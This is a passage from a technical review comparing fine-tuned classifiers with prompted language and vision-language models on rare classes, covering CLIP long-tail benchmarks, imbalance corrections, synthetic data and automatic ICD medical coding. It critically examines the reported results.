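To find out how much of the loss came from fine-tuning, Ben Baruch and colleagues used a method that Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, had developed for text models. A transformer works on a running list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer adds an update to it. Given the same hidden state, the original layer and the fine-tuned layer produce different updates, and the difference is what fine-tuning contributed. The method multiplies that difference by a factor λ:

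new state = old state + original update + λ × (fine-tuned update − original update)

The formula gives the fine-tuned model when λ = 1, and when λ = 0 every layer behaves as it did before fine-tuning. Nuti and colleagues had varied the factor between 0.75 and 1.25 and found that this steered a model's answers. Ben Baruch and colleagues lowered it to zero.

As λ fell from 1 to 0, recall rose from 67.9% to 89.2% on the rare dishes and from 34.3% to 77.7% on the rare aircraft. The advantage of using a different prompt from the one in training also disappeared, and on food the training prompt was better once λ fell below about 0.4. Fine-tuning therefore caused most of the rare-class errors and also made the training prompt the worse choice.

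These large recoveries are weaker evidence of suppression than they look, because at λ = 0 the layers use the original weights, which the researchers had kept in a separate copy. The original model's ability to recognise the rare classes does not show what the fine-tuned weights contain. The sweep also measured only the rare classes. Undoing the fine-tuning would lose much of the gain on frequent aircraft, and the zero-shot model's overall recall on aircraft is four points lower than the fine-tuned model's.

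The prompt switch is better evidence because it uses only the fine-tuned weights. It shows that these weights still hold some knowledge of the rare classes that the training prompt fails to bring out. Switching prompts recovered an average of only 6.0 points on food and 5.5 on aircraft, while removing the fine-tuning contribution recovered 21 and 43. The rest of the knowledge might be suppressed but not recovered by these prompts, or it might be lost.

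Another comparison in the paper points towards suppression. LoRA fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so deleting the additions restores the original model exactly. Models fine-tuned this way had a rare-class recall of 65.6% on food, the same as with full fine-tuning, and 4 to 6 points higher than with full fine-tuning on birds, aircraft and dogs. Most of the damage therefore occurred even when no original weight had changed. Full fine-tuning could cause similar damage in a different way, but there is no need to assume that it does.

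The study also measured how much of each answer came from fine-tuning, as a share of all the updates. The share was lower with a different prompt in all sixteen models. This agrees with the researchers' account, but the drops are tiny (from 0.0529 to 0.0518 for one food model), and the share fell for frequent classes as well as rare ones.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which several interchangeable expressions stood for each symbol. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only half of the expressions. The models soon stopped producing the other half, but for a long time they still represented the missing expressions internally almost exactly like the synonyms still in the training data, and could still predict what came next when one appeared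 in a sequence. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two processes also respond differently to the learning rate, the size of each training step. The time until the models stopped using an expression was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time until they lost the representation was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss of the representation to random drift in the weights. Weight decay made this loss happen sooner, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented it. They saw the same order of events in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

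The fast process resembles learning a class prior. Luo and colleagues calculated that the first fine-tuning step moves the outputs in proportion to the difference between the new and old probabilities. A classifier fine-tuned on the bank's messages would likewise quickly learn that fraud reports are rarely the right answer, before it forgot what a fraud report looks like. The grammar experiment covers only the case where the rare items are missing altogether, so extending its result to a class with ten examples is a plausible conjecture.

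Fine-tuning can also quickly damage performance. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) trained models on facts about individuals and then fine-tuned them on new individuals. Performance on the original facts collapsed within a few hundred steps. The paper describes much of the earlier knowledge as erased, though the collapse alone doesn't show whether it was erased or suppressed. The paper found no such damage when the fine-tuning data were a subset of the pretraining data, which is closer to the design of Luo and colleagues. Fine-tuning on an imbalanced classification task seems to lie between the two cases, since the pictures are new to the model but the classes are mostly familiar.

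### A first comparison in text, from 2023

*Benchmarking and Analyzing In-Context Learning, Fine-Tuning and Supervised Learning* (Groves, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find the point at which prompting overtakes fine-tuning. It used ChEBI, a database of chemicals that play a role in biology. ChEBI's entries are three-part statements, for example that a certain compound has the role of an androgen. The models had to tell true statements from false ones in three tasks. The false statements were random combinations in the first task and true statements with the order reversed in the second. In the third, they were true statements with the last part replaced by a closely related term, such as "estrogen" for "androgen".

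The researchers fine-tuned PubmedBERT, a version of BERT trained on medical abstracts, and trained simpler classifiers on word representations. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, received six examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning. With equal classes and about 55,000 training statements, the trained models did better than GPT-4 on all three tasks. The researchers then made the training data smaller and more skewed in four steps, down to about 3,100 statements with roughly one true statement for every ten false ones.

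GPT-4 overtook the trained models on the first task only in the last two settings, which had the scarcest and most skewed data. It never overtook them on the second task. On the third, it was ahead in every setting except the first, and PubmedBERT's F1 dropped to 0.47 in the last setting.

Groves and colleagues changed the size and the skew of the training data together, so their results don't show whether imbalance caused the reversal. Between the first setting and the last, the number of true statements fell from around 28,000 to around 280, because the training set shrank by a factor of 18 and the share of true statements by a factor of about 5.5. GPT-4's scores rest on only 100 statements per task, so they are uncertain by several points either way. Since only the training data became skewed, some of the trained models' decline must come from a prior that no longer matched the test set.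 Correcting for the prior could have reduced that decline.

The number of training labels alone can determine whether a fine-tuned classifier beats a prompted model. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* compared Jev, a commercial model that needs no training on the task, with DeBERTa fine-tuned on increasing numbers of labels. DeBERTa overtook Jev with 100 to 250 labels on hate speech. On one set of user requests it needed between 2,500 and 5,000, and on another it did not clearly overtake Jev even with the full training set. An adapter trained with a form of LoRA on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model needed at most 2,500 labels to overtake Jev on every dataset, though it did so only narrowly on one. An experiment that shrinks the training set as it increases the imbalance will therefore eventually have too few labels for the fine-tuned model to win, whatever the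 effect of the imbalance itself.

### Few text experiments isolate the skew

Few text experiments from 2025 and 2026 hold the amount of training data fixed, change only the skew and compare fine-tuning with prompting. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, by Nowak, Figge and Häussler, comes closest. In one study, the models classified software update notes by innovativeness, and in another they classified ideas in product reviews by originality. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models from OpenAI and models from Mistral on 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 examples, and compared the results with those from a full set of 2,000. At each size, one training set had equal classes and another had the natural proportions. They also compared each fine-tuned model with a prompted version of the same model, which makes the comparison as direct as the one in images.

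Balanced training data gave a higher peak macro-F1 in both studies. On the update notes, with the natural class proportions, the two Mistral models needed all 2,000 examples to outperform their prompted versions. With equal classes, Mistral Small did so at 1,000, while Mistral Large still needed 2,000. The two smaller GPT-4.1 models beat their prompted versions even with the fewest examples and the natural skew, while the largest fell behind at 500 examples before recovering. The skew therefore increased the number of examples some models needed for fine-tuning to beat prompting, but for others it did not change which method won. Because the experiment used only two mixtures and a single score averaged over the classes, it cannot show how recall on a rare label falls as the imbalance ratio grows.

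Meng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning Language Models for Robust Prediction of Diverse User Behaviors*, changed the skew in another way. Their models read a written log of what a smartphone user had done and predicted the next activity from a list of 37. Sixteen frequent activities made up over 97% of the data, and the largest class was more than 2,500 times the size of the smallest. The researchers tested on equal numbers of each activity. The average accuracy on the 21 rare activities was:

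| Model | Accuracy on rare activities |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on all the data | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on frequent activities only | 0.39 |

The prompted GPT-4o beat the fine-tuned Llama on rare activities, as the claim about prompting predicts. But GPT-4o is a different and much stronger model, and Llama itself improved on the rare activities when it was fine-tuned on the skewed data. In the image study, by contrast, fine-tuning lowered performance on rare classes below the zero-shot level. More surprisingly, the last row shows that removing the rare activities from the training data, a cut of less than 3%, raised accuracy on them by ten points. Meng and colleagues suggest that the frequent activities taught the model how the task works, and that its general knowledge then covered related activities it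 had not seen in training. In the image study, training without any rare images did the most harm. The two studies differ in task, model and amount of data, and neither result explains the other.

*MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a German competition on detecting defamatory posts, varied the class ratio and order of the examples in a few-shot prompt. Examples that matched the real class frequencies gave a higher average macro-F1 than balanced ones for all four models. The team still preferred balanced examples with the defamatory ones last, because it considered recall the most important measure for the task.

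Automatic prompt search, which tries many prompts and keeps those that score best on a labelled set, can also pass on that set's imbalance. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) found that searching on a set with an 80:20 split led to lower recall on the smaller class than searching on a balanced set. This held in all four combinations it tested, though in one the difference was within the margin of error. On one of the two tasks, no prompt was more accurate than always answering "No", so the differences there may mainly reflect which answer a prompt favours. The bank could therefore bias its prompted model against fraud reports, without any training, by choosing the prompt with the highest accuracy on its 1,000 messages.

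The missing experiment, which would vary only the degree of imbalance, would not be hard to build. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) made long-tailed versions of three standard text datasets (forum posts, film reviews and questions), but used them to study which examples are worth labelling. It also created extreme imbalance by merging many classes into one, which changes the task as well as the class frequencies. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) varied the size of an emotion-labelled training set, from 500 to 5,000 examples, rather than its imbalance. *Data Balancing Strategies* lists as an open question how to fine-tune large pretrained models on extremely imbalanced data without destroying their zero-shot abilities. Answering it for text would require comparing a fine-tuned model with its own prompted version on each rare class at half a dozen imbalance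 ratios, with the total size fixed in one series and the number of rare examples fixed in another.

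## Whether correcting for imbalance closes the gap

Many studies compare a prompted model with a classifier fine-tuned with the ordinary loss, which builds the class prior into every score. If the prompted model does better on rare classes, part of its lead may come from an error in the classifier that a small change to the loss would remove. The chemistry experiment by Groves and colleagues had this weakness, and the Amazon study of vision-language models tested only oversampling. A fairer test would correct the classifier for imbalance before the comparison and, ideally, use the same pretrained model for prompting and fine-tuning.

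The most complete tests of this kind come from long-tailed image recognition, where CLIP serves as both the fine-tuned classifier and the prompted model. Prompted CLIP converts the image and a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into vectors, then picks the class whose vector is closest to the image's. Like a prompted language model, it is given the classes in words and is not trained on the task, though it cannot follow instructions.

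### Reweighting and logit adjustment against prompted CLIP

Shi, Wei and Li (2025), in *LIFT+*, fine-tuned CLIP with seven different losses. ImageNet-LT has 5 to 1,280 training images per class and Places-LT has 5 to 4,980, but their test sets are balanced. All the fine-tuned versions kept CLIP's own weights frozen. They trained small added modules and an output layer that started from CLIP's vectors for the class names. Accuracy on frequent classes (more than 100 training images) and rare ones (fewer than 20) was:

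| Method | ImageNet-LT, frequent | ImageNet-LT, rare | Places-LT, frequent | Places-LT, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted CLIP | 69.0% | 67.2% | 37.5% | 45.9% |
| Ordinary loss | 86.0% | 43.3% | 56.3% | 24.8% |
| Larger margins for rare classes | 86.1% | 35.0% | 56.7% | 20.8% |
| Reweighting | 82.2% | 63.5% | 52.0% | 43.0% |
| Logit adjustment | 81.0% | 73.4% | 51.5% | 51.7% |

With the ordinary loss, the fine-tuned classifier beats prompted CLIP by 17 points on the frequent ImageNet classes and loses to it by 24 on the rare ones. Reweighting recovers 20 of those 24 points, but the classifier still trails on rare classes. Logit adjustment, here built into the loss, puts the classifier ahead on both groups in both datasets, so the rare-class result depends on which correction is used. The margin loss from Cao and colleagues, used without their deferred reweighting, does worse on rare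 classes than the ordinary loss.

On ImageNet-LT, prompted CLIP still has a smaller gap between frequent and rare classes than logit adjustment (1.8 points against 7.6), but it does worse on both groups. On Places-LT, it does better on the rare classes than on the frequent ones, so classes that are rare in the training set are not necessarily hard for a model that was not trained on that set.

The result holds for a larger CLIP, which got 72.3% on the rare ImageNet classes when prompted and 79.4% with the full method. The gap is much wider on iNaturalist 2018, where the larger CLIP got only 4.9% of the rare species right when prompted to name them and 86.5% after fine-tuning with logit adjustment. Even the smaller CLIP, fine-tuned with the ordinary loss, reached 71.2% on those species.

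These results have two limitations. Balanced test sets favour any method that removes the class prior, and the ordinary loss would look better on images with the training set's skew. CLIP dates from 2021, and current prompted models recognise images far better.

The strength of the prompted model also matters for text. *Automated item evaluation* (2026) predicts whether reviewers will accept or reject a test question. Accepted questions outnumber rejected ones by about two to one, so the study weights each class inversely to its frequency, which makes an error on a rejected question count about twice as much. Its prompted model is a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, which is too small to represent prompted models in general.

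### Resampling and thresholds

Resampling can mean repeating rare examples (oversampling) or discarding frequent ones, though Gao and colleagues point out that some of the discarded examples may hold useful information. SMOTE, the best-known refinement of oversampling, picks a rare example and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class, then creates a new example on the line between them.

BALLAD (2021), a method for fine-tuning CLIP, first trains all the weights on the skewed data, then freezes them and trains a small extra layer on resampled data. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* lists BALLAD's accuracy on ImageNet-LT as 79.1% on frequent classes and 69.8% on rare ones. Prompted CLIP got 69.2% and 67.7% in the same study. With resampling, the fine-tuned classifier beat the prompted one on rare classes, but by only two points.

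A yes-or-no classifier normally flags an item when its predicted probability exceeds 0.5. After training, the user can choose a different threshold for each class, using labelled examples held back from training. If the probabilities are reliable, the threshold that gives the highest F1 is half of that F1.

With two classes, moving the cut-off is the same as adding a constant to one logit, so it is a form of logit adjustment in which the constant is chosen from held-out data instead of class counts. In the simulation by Lyu and colleagues, moving the cut-off gave both classes the same recall. The bank would have to choose its cut-off from the few fraud reports it had held back. With five of them, one oddly worded report shifts the estimated recall by 20 percentage points.

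### Correcting only the rarer classes

Logit adjustment lowered CLIP's score on the frequent ImageNet classes by five points. Xiang and colleagues tried to limit this kind of loss when they fine-tuned Chinese language models to classify scholarly texts by field. Their method makes no adjustment if the labels are close to balanced. Otherwise it adjusts only the classes at or below the median size, at 0.15 of full strength, which reduces the adjustment for a class with 1% of the examples from 4.6 to 0.7. They supplement this with a weak version of the full correction and with training against small adversarial changes.

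The researchers split the classes into three bands by frequency and compared MacBERT, a Chinese relative of BERT, with and without the method on held-out texts:

| Task | Rare | Middle | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, 67 disciplines | 53.4% → 54.5% | 68.1% → 69.3% | 76.7% → 76.4% |
| Titles, 13 fields | 73.5% → 75.7% | 75.1% → 72.9% | 85.4% → 85.7% |

With the correction, frequent classes lost almost nothing, but rare classes gained little. On abstracts, the gap between them shrank only from 23 points to 22. On titles, the middle classes lost as much as the rare ones gained, perhaps because the correction favours the rarer half of the classes over neighbouring classes that it does not adjust. There are only 63 rare-class titles, and the table counts each one once per training run, so over three runs a gain of 2.1 points is four more correct answers out of 189. The study does not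 include a prompted language model for comparison.

### Training fewer weights

The number of weights changed in training can matter as much as the loss. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model*, the 2023 study that Shi and colleagues later extended, trained all of CLIP's weights on the long-tailed datasets. Although it used logit adjustment and initialized the output layer from the class names, accuracy on rare classes was still far below that of prompted CLIP.

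| Weights trained | ImageNet-LT, frequent | ImageNet-LT, rare | Places-LT, frequent | Places-LT, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted CLIP) | 69.2% | 67.7% | 38.3% | 45.9% |
| Output layer only | 77.6% | 68.0% | 49.1% | 48.2% |
| All | 82.2% | 53.8% | 51.6% | 36.2% |
| Output layer and small added modules | 81.3% | 73.4% | 51.7% | 50.9% |

To find the cause, the researchers examined the features. Training all the weights made the average feature vectors of different classes nearly perpendicular, which makes the classes easy to tell apart. It also meant that the training and test images of the rare classes no longer had the same spread around their class average.

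Logit adjustment cannot correct this mismatch. If the test classes are equally common, the probability that ordinary training produces is

p_train(y|x) ∝ p_test(y|x) × π_y × ζ_y, where ζ_y = p_train(x|y) / p_test(x|y)

Here x stands for the features of an image. Logit adjustment removes the class prior π_y but not ζ_y, which moves away from 1 when the network fits a rare class's few images too closely. Estimating ζ_y would take many more images of the class than are available, so the researchers tried to keep it near 1 by changing the features less.

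They first trained an arbitrary fraction of each weight matrix and froze the rest. Fractions between 0.1% and 2% worked best, and accuracy tended to fall as the fraction grew, even with the best learning rate for each. Training an arbitrary subset gave 72.2% accuracy on the rare ImageNet classes, about a percentage point below specially designed modules. Most of the benefit therefore comes from training few weights rather than from the design of the modules.

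Shi and colleagues fixed mistakes in the code, reran everything and found the same pattern. Full training scored 51.9% on the rare ImageNet classes. Light fine-tuning helped less reliably in the Amazon study, where one form of it, LoRA, helped on rare birds, aircraft and dogs but not on rare dishes.

The most direct test in text is on event detection, which means finding the word that signals an event and naming the event's type. *Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA for Improved Performance* (Al Monsur, Bommisetty and Kim, 2026) reports results on MAVEN, a set of Wikipedia articles with 168 event types. LoRA raised the macro-F1 of a small Llama model from 57.2 to 59.3 and that of a small Qwen model from 57.2 to 59.4. Micro-F1 also rose by two to three points, so the gain did not come with worse results on the frequent types. But LoRA lowered macro-F1 from 60.0 to 57.5 for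 BERT-large and from 57.3 to 51.0 for T5-large, an older Google model. RoBERTa-base, a BERT-style model, scored 61.4 without LoRA, close to the best result of 62.1.

This study did include prompted models, though none had more than 8 billion parameters. The best, Llama 3 8B with labelled examples in the prompt, had a micro-F1 of 64.0 and a macro-F1 of 54.1 on MAVEN. It trailed the best fine-tuned models by about five points on micro-F1 and eight on macro-F1, so here the prompted model lost more on the rare types. But the prompts did not describe the event types, which removes the main advantage prompting should have on a rare class.

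The reported gap is smaller on RAMS, where a fine-tuned RoBERTa has a macro-F1 of 30.9 against 28.2 for the prompted models. But the two scores follow different formulas, since the scores of models prompted with examples match the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall, while RoBERTa's score does not. Under that formula RoBERTa would score 35.0, a lead of almost 7 points. This larger gap, calculated from Al Monsur and colleagues' own precision and recall figures, weakens their suggestion that fine-tuning may add little on small datasets.

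### Rare examples written by a language model

Repeating ten fraud reports adds no information about how customers describe fraud. A language model's training text covers many kinds of fraud, so the model could write reports that the bank has not received yet. The usual procedure is to give the model the rare label, ask for new examples and add them to the classifier's training set. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) generates texts for rare patent categories in four forms, such as a standard patent or a list of questions and answers, while keeping the labels fixed.

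*Large Language Models for Imbalanced Classification* (2025) warns that 1,000 identical prompts can return 1,000 very similar examples. For tabular data, it proposes adding a different feature and value to the label in each prompt. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, a benchmark of augmentation methods for text, puts faithfulness to the class ahead of variety. Both can be right, because a classifier learns little from a hundred near-copies of one fraud report, but varied examples will mislead it if they are labelled as fraud and are really complaints about fees.

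*From Numbers to Narratives* (Hayat, Tridle and Hasan, 2026) used language models to detect rare events in tables. GPT-4o rewrote each row as a short description, such as one of a machine's temperature, torque and wear. The researchers then added reworded copies of the rare cases until the classes were equal in size, translating the descriptions into German and back and swapping in synonyms. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on the result with a form of LoRA. The competing classifiers worked on the original numbers and used SMOTE.

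| Rare event | F1 on rare class, best competitor | F1 on rare class, DistilBERT | Accuracy, same competitor | Accuracy, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine failure | 71.3 | 78.8 | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Student at risk | 53.8 | 65.9 | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| Faulty semiconductor | 31.0 | 32.0 | 84.4% | 67.1% |

On semiconductors, the rare-class score rose by one point while accuracy fell by 17, and even that gain is doubtful. About 1 part in 15 is faulty, so a classifier that is wrong on 33% of the parts could reach an F1 of at most 29 on the faulty ones, even if it caught them all. The machine-failure scores are also inconsistent. With 2,000 test records, the competitor's accuracy and F1 imply at least 56 failures, while DistilBERT's imply at most 43, so the two were apparently tested on different data. The student dataset has only 395 records.

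Hayat and colleagues included GPT-4o as a prompted baseline but reported only its F1 over all classes. Without examples, it scored 49 on machine failures, about what a classifier would score by labeling every machine healthy, while DistilBERT scored 87.5. On semiconductors, it scored 58.3 with five examples, compared with 55.5 for DistilBERT. A language model can relate little of what it has read to a description of 590 unnamed sensor readings, so these tabular datasets are a poor test of what prompting does well.

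### Keeping what the original model knows

The corrected CLIP classifiers that beat prompted CLIP were already hybrids, because their output layers started from CLIP's vectors for the class names. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* measured how much this contributed by trying other starting points, with the same logit adjustment and added modules each time:

| Starting point of the output layer | ImageNet-LT, rare | Places-LT, rare |
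|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.2% | 41.0% |
| Trained beforehand on frozen features | 68.4% | 46.2% |
| Average features of each class's training images | 69.4% | 48.8% |
| CLIP's vectors for the class names | 73.4% | 50.9% |
| Prompted CLIP, for comparison | 67.7% | 45.9% |

A classifier corrected for imbalance that does not use the class names can score below prompted CLIP or slightly above it, depending on how training starts. Using the names adds another two to four points on rare classes, while accuracy on frequent classes stays within about half a point whatever the starting point.

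Recall on rare classes fell when the Amazon study fine-tuned its vision-language models, even though every training prompt listed all 20 class names. That study trained the whole language part of the model with the ordinary loss, whereas the CLIP classifiers combined the names with logit adjustment and trained very few weights.

*Retrieval Augmented Classification for Long-Tail Visual Recognition* (Long, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes an older hybrid that adds the scores of an image classifier to those of a second branch, which finds the most similar training images and encodes their labels with CLIP's text encoder. On Places-LT, a classifier with logit adjustment alone scored 44.6% on frequent classes and 40.8% on rare ones, and adding the lookup raised these to 48.7% and 41.8%. Long and colleagues found that the lookup branch specialised in rare classes and let the other branch improve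 on frequent ones, which may be why the frequent classes gained more. They did not compare either version with a prompted model.

The prompt tuning method from Guo and colleagues (2026) keeps the learned vector for each class name close to the one that the frozen CLIP produces by penalising differences between them during training. With one image in the smallest class, this penalty raised the average score over 11 datasets from 71.9 to 72.5 and made results vary less between training runs. The full method scored 80.3 when every class had 16 images, 73.6 when the smallest class had four and 72.5 when it had one, so most of the drop came between 16 images and four. These scores also include classes left out of training, so they don't separately show the gain on rare classes or any loss on frequent ones. The comparison covers five other prompt tuning methods but not CLIP with an ordinary prompt.

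## Comparisons in medical coding, with thousands of rare labels

Hospitals summarise each patient's stay as a list of codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). They use the codes for billing and health statistics. The US version of the tenth edition has over 70,000 diagnosis codes, some as specific as W59.22, for a patient struck by a turtle. A coder spends about 30 minutes on an average inpatient case. The codes form a hierarchy. In A22.7, sepsis from anthrax, "A" stands for the chapter, "22" for the category and "7" for the specific condition. Sepsis after a medical procedure is in a different chapter, under T81.44.

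An automatic coder assigns codes to a discharge summary, the long note that doctors write when a patient leaves. Most studies use MIMIC, a database of records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The code for high blood pressure occurs in 83,773 admissions in the data used for *ShifaMind* (2026), an automatic coder designed to be interpretable. *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026) counts 16,155 different codes in MIMIC, so most of the 70,000 codes never occur there.

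### A classifier with separate weights for every code

Huang, Tsai and Chen (2022) developed PLM-ICD, the standard fine-tuned classifier for this task, because ordinary fine-tuning failed on the full set of codes. A BERT model with the usual output layer did reasonably well on the 50 most frequent codes in MIMIC-III, an older release of the database, with a micro-F1 of 0.654. On all 8,921 codes, its micro-F1 was 0.409 and its macro-F1, which counts every code equally, was 0.032.

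PLM-ICD starts from a relative of BERT pretrained on biomedical text. It cuts the note into segments, because a note averages 1,500 words and the model accepts only 512 tokens at a time, and computes a vector for every token. Each code i has a vector of its own that determines how much weight each token gets. The weighted average of the token vectors, Dᵢ, is a summary of the note for that code alone. A second vector, Lᵢ, turns the summary into a probability:

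pᵢ = sigmoid(⟨Lᵢ, Dᵢ⟩)

The classifier assigns every code whose probability exceeds a threshold.

These two vectors can learn which text indicates a code only from notes that carry it, so a code with no training notes has no usable vectors. MIMIC-III has 47,724 training summaries. If a code appears in ten of them, its class prior contributes log(10/47,714), or −8.5, to the logit, so the evidence in a note has to favour the code by nearly 5,000 to 1 before the probability reaches one half.

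In a 2023 comparison of such classifiers, Edin, Junge and colleagues found that a code's F1 rose with the logarithm of its number of training examples up to roughly 100 and then levelled off, according to *Code Like Humans* (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025). Going from one example to ten therefore helps as much as going from ten to 100. Above 100, other differences between codes matter more. *ShifaMind* scores 0.912 on a heart-related code with 11,267 admissions but only 0.545 on the code for a history of nicotine dependence, which has 62,803.

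### Looking codes up instead of learning them

Human coders do not memorise 70,000 codes. They look up a term in ICD's alphabetical index, find the most specific matching code in the hierarchy and follow a rulebook of 115 pages. Motzfeldt and colleagues built a system in which a language model follows the same procedure, with no training on the task:

1. The model copies out passages of the note that might justify a code, and a search tool finds the ten index terms most similar to each passage.
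2. The model picks the terms that fit, which gives a list of candidate codes.
3. The model checks the candidates against the note and the relevant chapter of the guidelines.
4. The model resolves conflicts between the remaining codes and returns the final list.

With the largest model, the first step found 62% of the correct codes, but only 6% of its candidates were right. The later steps raised precision to 40% but lowered recall to 47%.

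The test used MDACE, a set of MIMIC charts in which experts marked the words that justify each code. Most systems had to choose only among the roughly 1,000 codes that occur in MDACE:

| System | Codes to choose from | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| PLM-ICD | 6,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| 70B model, simple prompt listing the codes | 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Same 70B model, four steps | 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
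| OpenAI's o4-mini, four steps | 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| 235B model, four steps | 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Same 70B model, four steps | 70,000 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

With a simple prompt, the 70B model scored lower than PLM-ICD on both micro-F1 and macro-F1. Its two scores were closer together than PLM-ICD's, so its gap between frequent and rare codes was probably smaller, but that is little use to a hospital when both scores are lower. The four steps raised the same model's macro-F1 from 0.18 to 0.24, nearly level with PLM-ICD. The system beat PLM-ICD on macro-F1 only when it used stronger models, and even then its micro-F1 was lower.

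Motzfeldt and colleagues conclude that their system is better on rare codes, but they infer this from macro-F1 and give no scores by code frequency. MDACE has about 4,000 annotations for 1,000 codes, an average of four per code, and the test used only part of it. One extra correct answer can therefore raise a code's F1 from zero to 0.5 or more. The system's macro-F1 lead of 0.03, reported without a confidence interval, is at best weak evidence that it handles rare codes better.

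PLM-ICD may have benefited from training on MIMIC notes from the same hospital as the test charts, because it could learn which diagnoses are common there. The training data may also have hurt it, because many of the codes have no support in the notes they belong to. Motzfeldt and colleagues raise both points and leave open how the comparison would come out with cleaner data from another hospital.

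In the last row of the table, the system chooses among all 70,000 codes, which PLM-ICD cannot do. The index entry and the description replace the vectors that PLM-ICD has to learn, so a code needs no training examples. In a separate test, the researchers mixed the correct codes with similar wrong ones and varied what the model could see about each. The model did clearly better with short descriptions than with bare code numbers, and the chapter guidelines helped further, especially when there were many wrong candidates. When the codes change, a hospital could update such a system by replacing the reference files.

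The 70B model's macro-F1 dropped from 0.24 to 0.14 when it could choose from every code, 70 times as many as before. Retrieval was also weak for tumours, injuries and external causes, even when the search started from the passages that experts had marked.

### Scores by training frequency

In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) later measured directly what Motzfeldt and colleagues had inferred. They sorted codes into three bands by frequency in PLM-ICD's training data and computed micro-F1 for each band. They drew 150 MIMIC-IV notes, 50 per band, assigning each note to the band of its rarest code. They tested PLM-ICD, the four-step system and their own agent, which could use nine reference tools in any order, including searches of the index and the guidelines.

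| System | Rare (0–100 examples) | Uncommon (101–1,000) | Common (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 |
| Four steps, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 |
| Four steps, GPT-5.2 | 0.341 | 0.353 | 0.436 |
| Agent with tools, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without tools | 0.182 | 0.285 | 0.498 |

On rare codes, the four-step system with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.33 higher than PLM-ICD (95% confidence intervals 0.50 to 0.61 and 0.17 to 0.28). On common codes, PLM-ICD led by 0.05. The rare-code result is the clearest evidence in medical coding that a model without task training can do better on rare labels. However, the advantage depends heavily on lookup. Without tools, Opus scored slightly below PLM-ICD even on rare codes. It found 32% of the correct rare codes, but only 13% of the rare codes it proposed were right.

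Two features of the test probably enlarge the lead. The sample of notes has extra rare codes, which raises precision on those codes, especially for systems that predict them often. Yock and colleagues also used a single threshold for PLM-ICD, 0.45, chosen to give the best micro-F1, which depends mostly on common codes. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the best threshold for a code is half the highest F1 it can reach, so a code that can reach 0.3 needs a threshold near 0.15.

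More training examples might help PLM-ICD too. *Synthetic Clinical Notes for Rare ICD Codes* (2025) describes 90,000 artificial discharge summaries for retraining it, covering 7,902 codes. Neither comparison with the four-step system included a classifier corrected for imbalance, and such a correction might have recovered part of the 0.33.

The labels, on the other hand, may favour PLM-ICD on common codes. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (2020) found signs that MIMIC-III's coders had omitted some frequently assigned codes in up to 35% of cases. A classifier trained on the hospital's labels can learn to make the same omissions, while a model that follows the official rules loses points where the labels depart from those rules. In one of Yock's cases, a patient had suspected appendicitis or colitis, and the agent correctly coded both. It also coded the sleep apnoea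 in the patient's medical history, which was scored as a false positive because the hospital's coders had left it out.

### Where lookup fails

Motzfeldt and colleagues give the turtle code as an example of an extremely rare code that their system could in theory handle. It belongs to the chapter on external causes of injury, where the system does worst. Yock and colleagues collected 153 notes with codes for injuries or their causes. The four-step system with Opus scored between 0.01 and 0.03 in every frequency band, compared with 0.26 to 0.44 for PLM-ICD.

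ICD rules often require several linked codes for an accident, such as the injury, its cause and where it happened. The rules require a code for the place even when the note doesn't describe it in words that resemble an index entry. The four-step system searches once for each passage it has copied out, then works only with the results. The more flexible agent could search again, and its prompt specified which linked codes to look for. With Opus, the agent scored 0.28 on the rare codes in these notes and 0.36 on the uncommon ones, about the same as PLM-ICD, but on the common ones it scored 0.28 and PLM-ICD scored 0.44. Between 66% and 86% of the codes the agent missed, depending on the chapter, had never come up in any search.

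Across ordinary notes, the agent with Opus found 59% of the rare codes, but its final answers contained only 40% of them. It checked about 67,000 candidates and submitted fewer than 3% of them, and 56% of the submitted codes were right.

Combining the two approaches did not reliably help. When Yock and colleagues gave the agent PLM-ICD's suggestions as an extra tool, GPT-5.2 improved on rare codes and Opus got worse. Opus had been making about 35 index searches per note. With the suggestions, it spent more of its effort checking them and found fewer rare codes itself.

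### GPT-4 on rare codes, 2023 and 2024

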